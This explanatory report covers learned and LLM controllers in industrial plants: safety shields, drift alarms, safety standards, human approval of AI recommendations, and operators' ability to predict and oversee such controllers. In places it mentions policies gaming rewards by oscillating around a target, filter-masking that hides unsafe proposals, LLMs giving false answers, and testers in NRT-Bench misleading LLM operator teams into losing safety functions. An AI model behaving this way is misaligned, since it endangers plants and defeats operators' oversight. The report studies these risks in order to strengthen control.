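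Malik compares a single policy with a two-level design, in which a higher policy chooses a broad aim and a lower layer carries it out. Malik trained the controllers only on a small grid with 14 substations and ran a stress test there that began with a forced line outage. Malik then moved them to a much larger grid without retraining. Each run lasted up to 200 steps. A loading of 1.00 means a line is at its thermal limit.

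| Grid and controller | Average steps completed | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, outage: single policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, outage: single policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, outage: two levels with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid: single policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid: two levels, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
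| Large grid: two levels with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

In the stress test, the shield helped the single policy last three times as long. But the average peak loading was still 1.14, even though Malik presents the shield as enforcing the limit regardless of the policy. A likely reason is that the shield can refuse a harmful action but cannot undo an outage. If a line is already overloaded, doing nothing leaves it overloaded, so a fallback for this hazard would need to reduce the load.

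Peak loading alone does not show how often a controller's actions were vetoed. The two-level controller had about the same peak loading on both grids, 0.85 and 0.87, but its vetoes rose from one in every 800 steps to about one in 16. *Who Earns the Safety?* calls this the filter-masking problem. If a policy keeps proposing unsafe actions and a filter keeps repairing them, the record shows no violations and the policy looks safe. The paper's remedy is to penalise reliance on the filter during training.

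On the large grid, the single policy completed every run without a shield and with almost the lowest loading, which does not support Malik's conclusion that a single policy is insufficient for safety-critical grid control. The study is also a rough preprint by one author. It doesn't report the variation between runs, describes the shield's replacement action in two different ways, and still contains a note about inserting the charts. Malik acknowledges that the shield looks only one step ahead, so it can miss overloads that develop later, and that a real grid would need a fast and reliable model to replace the simulator.

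Evidence from real grids is scarce. Su and colleagues found that safe reinforcement learning is used in practice mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management.

### Monitoring for drift

A filter does not act when a process slowly gets worse but stays within its limits. When limescale narrowed the tank's inlet, the level sank to 1.93 m, which was still within the limits. To catch this, engineers can compare each measured level with the level the tank model predicted from the commanded inflow and the metered draw. The difference is called the residual.

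Small variations in the draw make the residual noisy. Assume that in normal operation it averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. An alarm at 3 cm would sound falsely in 0.27% of minutes, or about four times a day. Raising the threshold to 4 cm cuts this to about once in 11 days, but makes early limescale even harder to detect, because an inlet that delivers 2% too little shifts the residual by only 0.18 cm.

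Averaging over a day works much better. If the errors are independent, the average of 1,440 residuals has a standard deviation of 0.026 cm. An alarm threshold of three times that value, about 0.08 cm, would cause about one false alarm a year, and a 2% loss would almost certainly trigger the alarm within a day. In a real tank, errors in neighbouring minutes tend to be alike, so engineers would have to set the threshold from records of normal operation. They would also have to keep the baseline fixed, which the leak detector does not do.

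The alarm cannot identify the cause, because a biased flow meter produces the same steady residual as a blocked inlet. The learned policy also does not always perform worse when the residual changes. Engineers therefore need a separate threshold for a measure of the controller's performance, such as the average distance from the target level. CISA recommends setting thresholds for returning a plant to its non-AI system when the AI's outputs fall below the required performance or safety.

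For the tank, a daily residual above 0.08 cm might prompt an inspection, while a daily average level below 1.95 m might return control to the PI loop. With two thresholds, a false drift alarm leads to an inspection but leaves the controller running.

### What the safety standards cover

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment, such as an interlock, working correctly. Its basic international standard is IEC 61508. The technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted sorts AI technology into three classes by how well such standards can deal with it. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing standards, while class II needs additional methods. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. According to the report, deep-learning models are more likely to belong to class II or III.

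The report also sorts AI by its use. Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, and level B covers AI that engineers use only to develop one. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, engineers have separated the AI well enough that it cannot affect the safety function, so existing safety methods apply whatever the AI's class, even if the system keeps learning. At the other levels, the scheme assumes that learning stops before use.

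The report's example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A learned controller can do this, so it may not qualify as level D, as engineers who rely on limits would like. If the tank's interlock fails on one demand in 1,000 and a conventional controller triggers it once a year, an overflow should occur about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller runs the tank close to its limit and triggers the interlock every week, the interval falls to about 19 years, even though the interlock is as reliable as before.

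New rules on AI are close but unfinished, and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 remains in force. IEC's catalogue entry for part 1 of the third edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), lists the document as still in development and gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

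A draft scope of the same title from BSI, the British standards body, applies part 1 to class I algorithms. It applies part 1 to class II only in combination with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, and gives no way to apply it to class III. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project listing, TS 22440 will also cover conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, which is the arrangement on the tank. TS 22440 was still in draft in spring 2026. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the comment period for its third part, which contains examples, ended on 11 April.

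ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers AI in road vehicles, and the IEC 61511 series covers safety instrumented systems in the process industry. A plant can already build a conventional interlock around a learned controller under established standards, but the detailed international requirements for a class II network inside the safety function are not yet final.

### What operators still need to know

Operators need to see how often the filter intervenes and by how much. If the tank's filter normally intervenes at random times, averaging three a week, nine or more interventions should occur in only about one week in 260. Such a week warrants investigation even if the level never passed 3.00 m.

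A rising intervention rate can have several causes. Users may have changed their habits, a sensor may be failing, the policy may no longer match the process, or someone may have installed a new version or tightened the limits. Comparing the proposed commands with the final ones helps narrow down the cause. If the policy proposes the same commands as last month in the same conditions but the filter now rejects them, the filter's settings or inputs have probably changed. If the proposals themselves have changed, the cause is more likely to be the policy or its inputs.

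A rate of zero may mean that the filter has stopped working, or that someone bypassed it during maintenance and forgot to restore it. Engineers can check by disconnecting the filter's output from the valve and then sending the filter a command that it should reject.

Operators also need a list of the hazards that no limit covers. The filter in the worked example has no lower limit on the tank level, so it would let the tank run dry. It also does not limit valve movements, so it would pass every command from the policy that bobbed around its target to collect a bonus. Writing a complete list of limits is hard, as the engineers at the commercial cooling plants found. Where no limit exists, safety still depends on someone noticing what the policy is doing.

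Operators need to know what the filter measures and what it assumes, as well as the limits, the fallback and the trigger. If the draw meter sticks, an operator who knows that the filter relies on it will switch to the fallback, but one who knows only the 3.00 m limit may see a steady reading and trust the filter.

Finally, they need to practise switching in both directions. CISA wants a plant's safety and incident plans to include procedures for bypassing or replacing an AI system. If the fallback is manual control, the crew must also be able to take over in time.

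Returning to the learned controller needs stricter conditions than leaving it. If control switched to the PI loop at 2.90 m and back at 2.89 m, it could go back and forth every few minutes. A better rule would keep the PI loop running the valve until the level had stayed below 2.50 m for half an hour, an operator had found the cause of the switch, and the two gauges agreed. The learned controller could then run in shadow mode, with its proposals shown on the screen but not sent to the valve, until the operator was satisfied that the filter would pass them.

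## The view that learned controllers should advise and not act

A filter can enforce only the limits that somebody has written down. For hazards outside those limits, the most restrictive view relies on a person's judgement. The learned system recommends an action, and an operator decides whether to carry it out.

People who hold this view point out that nobody can list in advance every situation in which a learned controller will go wrong, and that its mistakes have physical effects. An operator may also know things that no sensor measures. Suppose the controller recommends opening a spare inlet pipe to the tank while fitters are working on the pipe. The operator knows they are there because he or she signed their work permit that morning, but the controller has no data about them.

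The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional association that writes industrial standards, shares some of these worries. Its November 2025 position paper, *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, describes large machine-learning systems as essentially black boxes and says that industry has no well-established way of assuring their safety. A post on its blog, ISA Interchange, goes further, saying that AI should only speed up analysis and highlight patterns, while people stay responsible for decisions. If nobody can certify a controller, having a person check each action could compensate, provided the person is able to check it.

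### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and its partners, nine agencies from seven countries, published the fullest official version of this advice on 3 December 2025. They tell owners of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decision. The advice does not call for a ban. Their reasons are safety and delay, since an AI system may respond too slowly for the process. Delay is a weak reason for adding a person, though, because a person will usually slow the response further.

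The agencies also warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. If the tank's controller sets the inflow two litres per second too high, the level rises 6 cm a minute. An operator who looks at the screen every ten minutes may not notice until the water is 60 cm above target.

Where AI changes the control logic itself, the agencies suggest adding points at which a person has to step in. A safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state could trigger this intervention. For systems that only advise, the agencies suggest putting recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. A recommended new gain for the tank's PI loop would then get the same review as an engineer's proposal.

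The agencies are stricter about LLMs. They advise against using LLMs for safety decisions because an LLM can make up a plausible but false answer. Having a person decide does not remove this risk. The agencies note that false information given to decision-makers can lead to unsafe conditions, damaged equipment and halted production.

The agencies therefore want staff to learn to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. If the tank's main gauge reads below the true level, the controller will recommend more water, and the advice will look right on the screen. Staff can discover the error only from evidence the controller doesn't use, such as the second gauge. The agencies also recommend asking for explanations of AI decisions, but they consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough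 for industrial plants.

According to the agencies, keeping people involved improves safety and reliability and keeps operators in practice. The last benefit would partly answer Lisanne Bainbridge's argument that automation erodes the skills people need when it fails. The agencies cite no experiments for any of these benefits. Their guidance is also voluntary, so it does not legally prevent a deployer from putting a learned controller in active control.

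### Where suppliers would draw the line

A working group of control-system suppliers had already proposed a more precise rule in the briefing *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (April 2025). ISA and its cybersecurity alliance hosted the group, whose members came from NERC and from companies such as ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric. The briefing states that it is not an official ISA position, and ISA's own paper sets no dividing lines.

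The group sorts uses by how critical the controlled system is and by the type of AI. Generative AI, which includes LLMs, produces new text or other content.

| Controlled system | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Most critical, such as nuclear safety systems | Guides the operator, who decides | May act by itself |
| Moderately critical | Recommends specific actions to the operator, who decides | May act by itself |
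| Least critical | May take limited actions by itself | May act by itself |

The suppliers therefore reject the advice-only view for most of the controllers described so far. They would even accept machine learning in advanced safety instrumented systems. They argue that machine learning can be deterministic, so engineers can test it, whereas generative AI may respond differently to the same input.

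Determinism is a weak reason for treating controllers and LLMs so differently. A deterministic controller also repeats its mistakes. In the operators' exercise, the policy commanded six litres per second when the hydrant took twelve, and it would do so every time. Engineers can also remove most of the randomness from an LLM's output without making its advice more accurate. The suppliers have a commercial interest too, since most of them already sell AI products.

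One of the group's own fictional cases also shows that a human decision-maker may add little. A grid operator called Jim sets the maximum load for a charging station on the advice of an AI assistant, which relies on a machine-learning forecast. The forecast is wrong, the line feeding the station overloads, and the area loses power. Jim made the decision, but he had no better information than the assistant. The group concludes that software checks against live grid measurements would have warned him sooner.

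### Guidance and tests from 2026

LLM agents have improved since the December guidance, but official advice is still cautious. Six of the agencies that worked on that guidance published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. It covers LLM agents in ordinary IT systems and refers readers to the December guidance for industrial systems.

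The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Organisations should increase an agent's independence in stages and reduce it after failures. Moderate-stakes actions should require agreement among several agents, and high-stakes actions should also require a person's approval. Cybersecurity Dive quotes system resets and deleting critical records as examples of actions that need human approval. The agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. In August, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to keep a person reviewing and approving what agents do.

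Agreement between agents adds little assurance if they all rely on the same faulty data. Two agents that read the tank's stuck draw meter will both conclude that the draw is 0.004 m³/s. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) reviews earlier work on LLM agents for power systems and finds that none of it tested what happens when someone corrupts the evidence used by both an agent and the check on its actions.

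#### Recovering from faults in a simulated plant

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested LLM agents that acted without human approval in simulations of a four-tank mixing unit and a chemical reactor. After a fault, one agent chose a recovery plan and another turned it into actions. A simulator tested the actions, and fixed rules checked the result against interlocks and operating limits. If the plan failed, the agents received feedback and tried again. If they found no acceptable plan in time, control passed to a conventional fallback.

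| Simulated plant | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit, five kinds of fault | 50 of 50 runs succeeded | 41 of 50 |
| Reactor, three kinds of fault | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The published totals for the mixing unit, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, appear to include ten runs without a fault.

GPT-4o-mini did worst when the reactor's cooling valve stuck almost closed, succeeding in only four of ten runs. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten, typically after about two corrections. In the mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini never left out a device that the plan required, but it sometimes also switched on a degraded pump. An operator who checked only for the required devices would have missed this mistake.

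Both models are small and cheap, so their failures do not show what newer LLMs can do. The successes are also limited evidence, because Vyas and colleagues ran each fault only ten times per model, gave the agents the diagnosis, and assumed that the simulator represented the plant well. They acknowledge that the simulator cannot test a response to a fault that nobody has modelled.

The results still challenge the advice-only view, because the simulator and fixed rules checked the plans in place of a human approver. The average run took 33 to 52 seconds, including these checks, and a person might not have checked the plans as thoroughly in that time. However, some recoveries involved a choice that a plant manager might want a person to make. For example, when deposits in the reactor reduced its cooling, the agents lowered the feed and accepted less production.

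Deliberate attacks are another concern. According to *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, LLMs acted as the operators of a simulated nuclear control room in a test called NRT-Bench. Testers could make the LLM teams lose critical safety functions by misleading them over several messages.

### When approval is only nominal

Human approval protects a plant only if the approver can tell good recommendations from bad ones in the time available, because otherwise the controller is effectively making the decision.

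Suppose the tank's controller makes a recommendation every five minutes and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking all 288 recommendations a day would take 9.6 hours. An operator desk that supervises five such controllers would need 48 hours of checking a day, so operators would have to approve most recommendations unchecked.

The approval record would not show whether operators can catch bad recommendations. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, an operator who approves everything makes the right choice 99.9% of the time. A deployer can test the operators by mixing some bad recommendations into a simulator session and counting how many they reject. If they reject only three out of twenty, the approval step provides little protection.

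In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee such algorithms and found two main problems. The evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do the oversight the policies expect. The policies also make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the people who use the algorithms.

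Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before they rely on human oversight. Green also wants them to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works and to give the public a chance to review the decision.

His evidence does not transfer directly to a control room. Government decisions about bail or benefits may never have a clear right answer, whereas the tank's level shows the effect of a command within minutes. But his demand for evidence still applies. A deployer who says that operators will catch bad recommendations can test that claim before relying on it.

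Later writers have asked what would make oversight effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that overseers need enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. At the tank, the operator must be able to stop the valve and read the second gauge, be alert, and not lose a bonus by slowing production. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Johann Laux, 2023) accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes institutions that also check the overseers. Both papers are useful replies to Green, but they are mainly conceptual and do not show that operators in a real control room would meet the conditions.

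### What advice-only control costs

Even a competent operator will reject some good recommendations. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, and the operator catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects 2% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 recommendations, the operator stops five bad actions and about 200 good ones. Requiring approval is then worthwhile only if a bad action does at least 40 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is likely if the bad action could flood a building, but less likely if it only wastes a little electricity.

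Waiting for approval also makes control worse. If users suddenly draw an extra five litres per second, the tank's level falls 15 cm a minute. A PI loop starts to respond at once, but a controller that waits three minutes for approval lets the level fall 45 cm before it responds.

Delay also reduces efficiency. If a cooling controller recommends new settings every five minutes and each approval takes two minutes, the plant spends 40% of its time on the previous settings. Approving recommendations also takes work, which Google's operators complained about with their advisory system.

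Some processes, such as steadying an aircraft or braking a car in an emergency, are too fast for a person to approve each command. Under the advice-only view, conventional automation has to control these processes, and the deployer gives up any improvement a learned controller could have offered.

An advisory system also needs a rule for when no operator responds. Advice to fill the tank before a heavy draw at 06:00 is useless at 06:10, and carrying it out late could overfill the tank if the draw has already ended. Each recommendation should therefore have an expiry time, after which the conventional controller continues without it.

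### Tasks suited to advice

Advice works best when operators have time to check it, can use evidence that the AI system did not supply, and can safely wait. The table applies these conditions to some typical tasks.

| Task | Time to decide | Possible check | Is advice workable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling maintenance | Days or weeks | Inspecting the equipment | Yes |
| Preventing grid overloads tomorrow | Hours | A separate power-flow calculation | Yes |
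| Raising the tank's target before a busy period | About 20 minutes | Production schedule and second gauge | Yes |
| Recovering a slow process from a fault | Minutes | Simulator and written procedures | Only if operators can finish the checks in time |
| Setting the tank's inflow all day | Under five minutes each time | Flow meters and second gauge | No, there are too many decisions |
| Emergency braking | Under a second | None in time | No |

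CISA's fictional example of a good use is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. In the agencies' related monitoring example, the system can read the plant's data but cannot change anything. A wrong prediction might lead the owner to replace a part too early, but engineers have time to inspect the generator first. NERC's white paper states that the operator must have the final say, a rule that is easiest to follow for tasks like this.

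LLM agents may also be useful for grid studies. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) is a pilot benchmark in which agents look for pairs of equipment failures that would overload a simulated grid and propose remedies. It measures whether agents stop searching too early and whether they support their claims with evidence. An engineer can rerun the calculation for any pair an agent reports, but has to search separately for dangerous pairs the agent missed.

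For faster processes, operators can approve a target and leave the individual commands to conventional automation. At 05:40, for example, the learned system might recommend raising the tank's target to 2.30 m by 06:00. The operator checks the schedule and the second gauge, then approves once. The PI loop moves the valve and responds immediately if the draw changes. In Vyas and colleagues' reactor, LLM agents similarly proposed targets and PID loops carried them out.

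Deployers can also use advice as a trial before active control, as Yokogawa did when operators typed in the valve positions its controller proposed. A good safety record from such a trial can be misleading, because the operators may have rejected the worst proposals. Before letting the controller act by itself, deployers should work out what would have happened if it had carried out each rejected proposal.

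## Can operators predict what a learned controller will do?

Operators need a mental model that lets them roughly predict what the policy will do, whether they train through theory or practice. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to test for this: next-action prediction, in which people see a situation and say which action the agent will take, and goal prediction, in which they say which goal its training rewarded. For the tank, an operator might have to name the inflow the policy will command at 1.90 m, or recognise that a policy that keeps the level oscillating around 2.00 m is collecting a bonus.

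People can learn where a system is unreliable. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports experiments in which as few as five confident errors lowered people's trust in later interactions. When the system's confidence was misleading for one type of input, people trusted it less on that type. But an operator who has learned to distrust a controller during heavy draws may still be unable to predict what it will do during them.

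### A model card, a practice round or neither

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of getting to know an AI agent. The 60 participants were university students and staff aged 18 to 39 who played or had played video games. Each flew a simulated aircraft in four rounds of four minutes, while the agent flew another. Together they had to identify targets and the weapons that some targets carried.

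One group of 20 first read a six-page model card, a document describing the agent's decision rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another practised with the agent for one round. The third learned only how to give it commands. After the last round, everyone answered three questions about what the agent would do.

| | Model card | Practice round | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
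| Near target or distant cluster? | 60% correct | 47% | 45% |
| Will it detour to targets on its way? | 80% | 89% | 75% |
| Will it favour an area with six more targets? | 45% | 47% | 30% |
| Average points per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |

The gain on the quiz was not statistically significant (p = 0.37), and the game scores were almost the same. With so few questions and people, a quiz difference of less than about half a point would be hard to tell from chance, so the study could have missed a real benefit. But the quiz scores were also low. Guessing would earn 1.5 if every question had two possible answers, as the published example did.

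The last question shows how hard exact prediction is. The agent favoured an area only if it held at least seven more targets than the next busiest. The difference in the question was six, so the right answer was no, but fewer than half of each group gave it. This agent followed rules written by its designers, whereas a learned policy may have no such threshold to explain to operators.

Preparation more clearly affected how people used the agent. The agent's aircraft could take more damage, and both prepared groups gave it the dangerous work of identifying weapons more often than the control group did, especially in the first two rounds. Readers of the model card tended to leave all of that work to the agent, which was safe but ruled out the bonus for finishing early. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent set its own priorities, although they reported more effort and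 frustration. Bowers and colleagues measured trust by questionnaire but do not report how it differed between the groups. They recommend combining documents, structured training and free experimentation.

### Choosing which examples to show

An operator who watches a controller for a week sees mostly ordinary cases. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) instead select a few recordings to help people decide when to stop an agent and take over.

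To score a selection, they train a simple model on those recordings alone and test how well it predicts the agent's actions in others:

score = average of ln(probability the model gave to the action the agent took)

If the model gave that action a probability of 80%, the case contributes ln 0.8, or −0.22, to the average. If the probability was 10%, it contributes −2.30. The closer the average is to zero, the more people can learn from the selection about the agent's other behaviour. A search program looks for the selection whose average is closest to zero.

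In the experiment, 160 people watched five recordings of a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. Menkes and colleagues had built the car to drive well in three lanes but only accelerate or only brake in the leftmost lane. Participants then saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair in which they would take over. Five of the pairs had a right answer. People who had watched a high-scoring selection of recordings chose better than those who had watched a low-scoring one (p = 0.02).

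Every group had recordings, so the experiment does not show that a selection of recordings is better than none. The task was also easier than an operator's, because one scene in each scored pair required a takeover, whereas in real use nobody tells the operator that something is about to go wrong.

In an earlier pilot test, people who saw a selection containing a collision tended to associate the agent with other collisions, regardless of its speed or lane changes. Similarly, a crew that sees the tank's policy cause one dramatic overflow might watch for overflows and miss a slowly falling level.

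### Whether a lesson in machine learning helps

In 2022, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin studied how lessons in machine learning affect laypeople's reliance on models. Researchers have since tried other kinds of lesson. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), for example, proposes having people debug an AI system so that they rely on it more appropriately.

Raising people's knowledge is the easier part. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people took a lesson in which they played a language model in training. They scored 55.22 on an AI-literacy scale, against 51.44 for a control group, with clear gains on data and basic concepts. The groups did not differ significantly on items about AI persuasion. A higher literacy score does not show that an operator would reject a bad command.

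Koyuturk et al. (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, measure performance more directly. Participants rank items for survival scenarios with a chatbot's help before and after a video lesson, and the researchers compare these rankings with those of experts. Every participant watches the same general introduction to AI, and only the second video differs, so comparing the groups can show the value of specific advice about chatbots that agree too readily, but not the value of the general introduction.

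People may understand a warning and still not act on it. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), online participants followed wrong recommendations even when they could usually do the task alone, had information pointing to very low confidence in the system, and had the expertise to understand that information. However, they rejected wrong recommendations more often than right ones. On the tank, an operator who knows what a 90% interval means might still accept a forecast whose interval is very wide.

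The aircraft study gives weak evidence about general knowledge, although its agent did not learn. In the control group, people with experience of AI or machine learning averaged 1.69 on the quiz, against 1.14 for the others. Among people who had read the card or practised, the order reversed: experienced people averaged 1.45 and the others 2.11. These differences may be due to chance, since the groups were small, and experience was not randomly assigned. Bowers and colleagues suggest that experienced people applied expectations that did not fit this agent. People without experience also had misconceptions, such as that every machine-learning system keeps learning while in use. This supports teaching general principles as questions to ask about a controller.

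### What an explanation can show

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one decision, from global ones, which concern the whole policy. A local explanation for the tank might identify the production schedule as the input that mattered most, or divide the expected reward into parts for level error and valve movement. A global explanation might be a set of recordings, or a decision tree fitted to imitate the policy. Because the tree is a separate model, it can misrepresent the policy.

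In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of explanation on 100 people recruited online. They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding them for one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Participants saw an explanation of one agent's behaviour and chose which of the four goals it had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

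| What the explanation showed | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image of the parts of the screen that influenced the decision | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, but they identified the goal about half as often from the sentence. Those who were "very confident" after reading it were right only 20.8% of the time. The highlighted image misled people. For each of the four goals, their most common answer was wrong. They apparently assumed that the agent used a highlighted object for the same purpose as they would.

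The chart of expected rewards did help participants identify one goal. About half of them recognised the agent that lost lives on purpose, probably because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. A similar chart could help an engineer notice a badly chosen reward, even if it helped little with ordinary operation.

Explanations can work well when they address what people are trying to predict. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation written by a language model and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 to 18 times as high with these explanations as with no explanation or either of two simpler kinds. Results did not differ significantly from those with explanations written by human experts. However, participants had just watched the agent follow a particular pattern,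 so the test does not show whether they could predict its behaviour in an unfamiliar situation.

People's ratings can also understate how much a summary helps them. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a study in which 20 people answered questions about how several agents divided up their tasks. They answered better with a new kind of summary than with a flowchart-style one, but showed only a limited preference for the new one.

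#### More trust without better judgement

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people making decisions with an AI system followed its advice when it was right or rejected it when it was wrong. The system was right in 75% of trials. One group saw only its overall advice, while others also saw the separate advice behind it, explanations, or both. People followed right advice or rejected wrong advice in 61.8% of trials with overall advice alone and 66.9% with both additions.

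People with more information scored higher because they followed the AI more often and most of its advice was right. They were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Across all the groups, people rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. They would have scored 75% by accepting everything.

A deployer who tests explanations should count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately. If operators accept more good commands but also more bad ones, the explanations have increased their trust without improving their judgement.

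When people see an explanation also matters. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that lets air traffic controllers replay an agent's decisions step by step. Its designers intend it for training and review, because that much detail would burden controllers unnecessarily during routine work. On the tank, crews could replay the previous night's unusual commands at a shift meeting and see only a short note while the plant runs.

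### Policies that people can read

A policy that is simple enough to read may not need an explanation. In the simulated pole-balancing task that Hein and colleagues used, the best readable policies, which were short rules and equations, had average penalties of 2.69 to 2.80, where lower is better. A neural network trained with a similar search method averaged 2.83, and a PID controller averaged 3.04. Two if-then rules were enough to achieve 2.72, but a two-rule version that ignored one of the four inputs had a penalty of 3.30.

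Hein and colleagues assumed that equations and rules are understandable because of their form. They did not test whether people understood them. The equation that balanced their physical pole illustrates the difference:

force = 25θ − θ₉ / (0.65 + v₈) + p₇ + u₁

θ is the pole's current angle, and θ₉ is its angle nine steps earlier. v₈ is the pole's angular velocity eight steps earlier, p₇ is the cart's position seven steps earlier, and u₁ is the cart's velocity one step earlier. An engineer can calculate every command from this equation. Someone watching the cart could hardly do so in real time, because the answer depends on measurements from five different moments. An engineer can also find a weak spot by reading the equation, because the fraction becomes very large when v₈ is close to −0.65.

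Readable policies are therefore more useful to engineers, who have time to calculate, than to operators who have to anticipate the next command. A direct test would give operators the rules and a situation and have them predict the controller's next action. *ReShap* (2026) uses this design with scenes from Atari games, and separately asks people how much they trust each agent.

### When an update moves the errors

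A good mental model can become harmful when the system changes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), using a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI assistant recommended an answer for each object. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed for them, which earned nothing.

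Suppose Marvin is right 80% of the time and all its errors are on blue squares, which make up 20 of every 100 objects. A worker who has learned this accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns $3.20. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%, but its 15 errors are now on objects for which the worker trusts its recommendations.

| Situation | Recommendations accepted | Earnings per 100 objects |
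|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 right | $3.20 |
| Errors in new places, worker unaware | 65 right, 15 wrong | $0.20 |
| Errors still only on blue squares, worker unaware | 80 right | $3.20 |
| After either update, once the worker knows the new errors | 85 right | $3.40 |

If relearning takes 100 objects, the worker loses $3.00 in the meantime and then gains only 20 cents per 100 objects. The worker needs another 1,500 objects to recover the loss.

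In the experiment, workers judged 150 objects, and an update after the 75th raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers earned less than they would have with no update if it introduced errors in new places, but more if it only removed old errors.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example above, it is 65/80, or 0.81. They retrained ordinary models on more data for three tasks, including predicting deaths in hospital. Every new model was more accurate overall, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Penalizing new errors during training improved compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

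A deployer could calculate the same score for a controller. If the old version handled 200 recorded situations acceptably and the new one handles 190 of them, the score is 0.95. The crews should practise the other ten before the change.

The most accurate model may not be the most useful. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) considers people who either accept a recommendation or spend time solving the problem themselves. A less accurate model can be more useful to them if they can safely accept more of its recommendations unchecked.

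#### Later tests of updates

People may not notice a model update. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked online participants to identify people in historical photographs with the help of facial recognition. Each participant did eight searches, and the system could switch between a 2017 model and a 2021 model without notifying them. Mohanty and colleagues also asked ten regular users of a photo-identification website to keep diaries for two weeks while comparing the two models. The researchers found that people had difficulty noticing changes and developed conflicting theories about how the models behaved.

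Telling people about an update is not enough if they assume it is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested this in *Assessing Policy Updates* with learned policies and 280 online participants. An agent moved through a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants corrected its actions over five rounds, and after each round the system offered a new policy that fitted their corrections. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

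One group saw the old and new policies side by side in the scene they had just corrected. Another saw them in a scene chosen to maximize the difference between the policies' scores. A third saw them in a random scene, and a control group received only a notice and had to accept the update.

When an update made the agent worse across a range of scenes, people who had seen the most revealing scene chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who had seen the corrected scene chose correctly 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Many of them saw that the agent had fixed the fault they had pointed out and concluded that it had improved overall. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, with average ratings of 4.90 and 4.98.

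This exposes a weakness in the half-day exercise for the tank's operators, in which the engineer reruns only familiar cases on a new version. The engineer should also search the simulator for situations where the two versions' results differ most, and show those to the crews. The search can find only faults that the simulator can reproduce.

### From game players to plant operators

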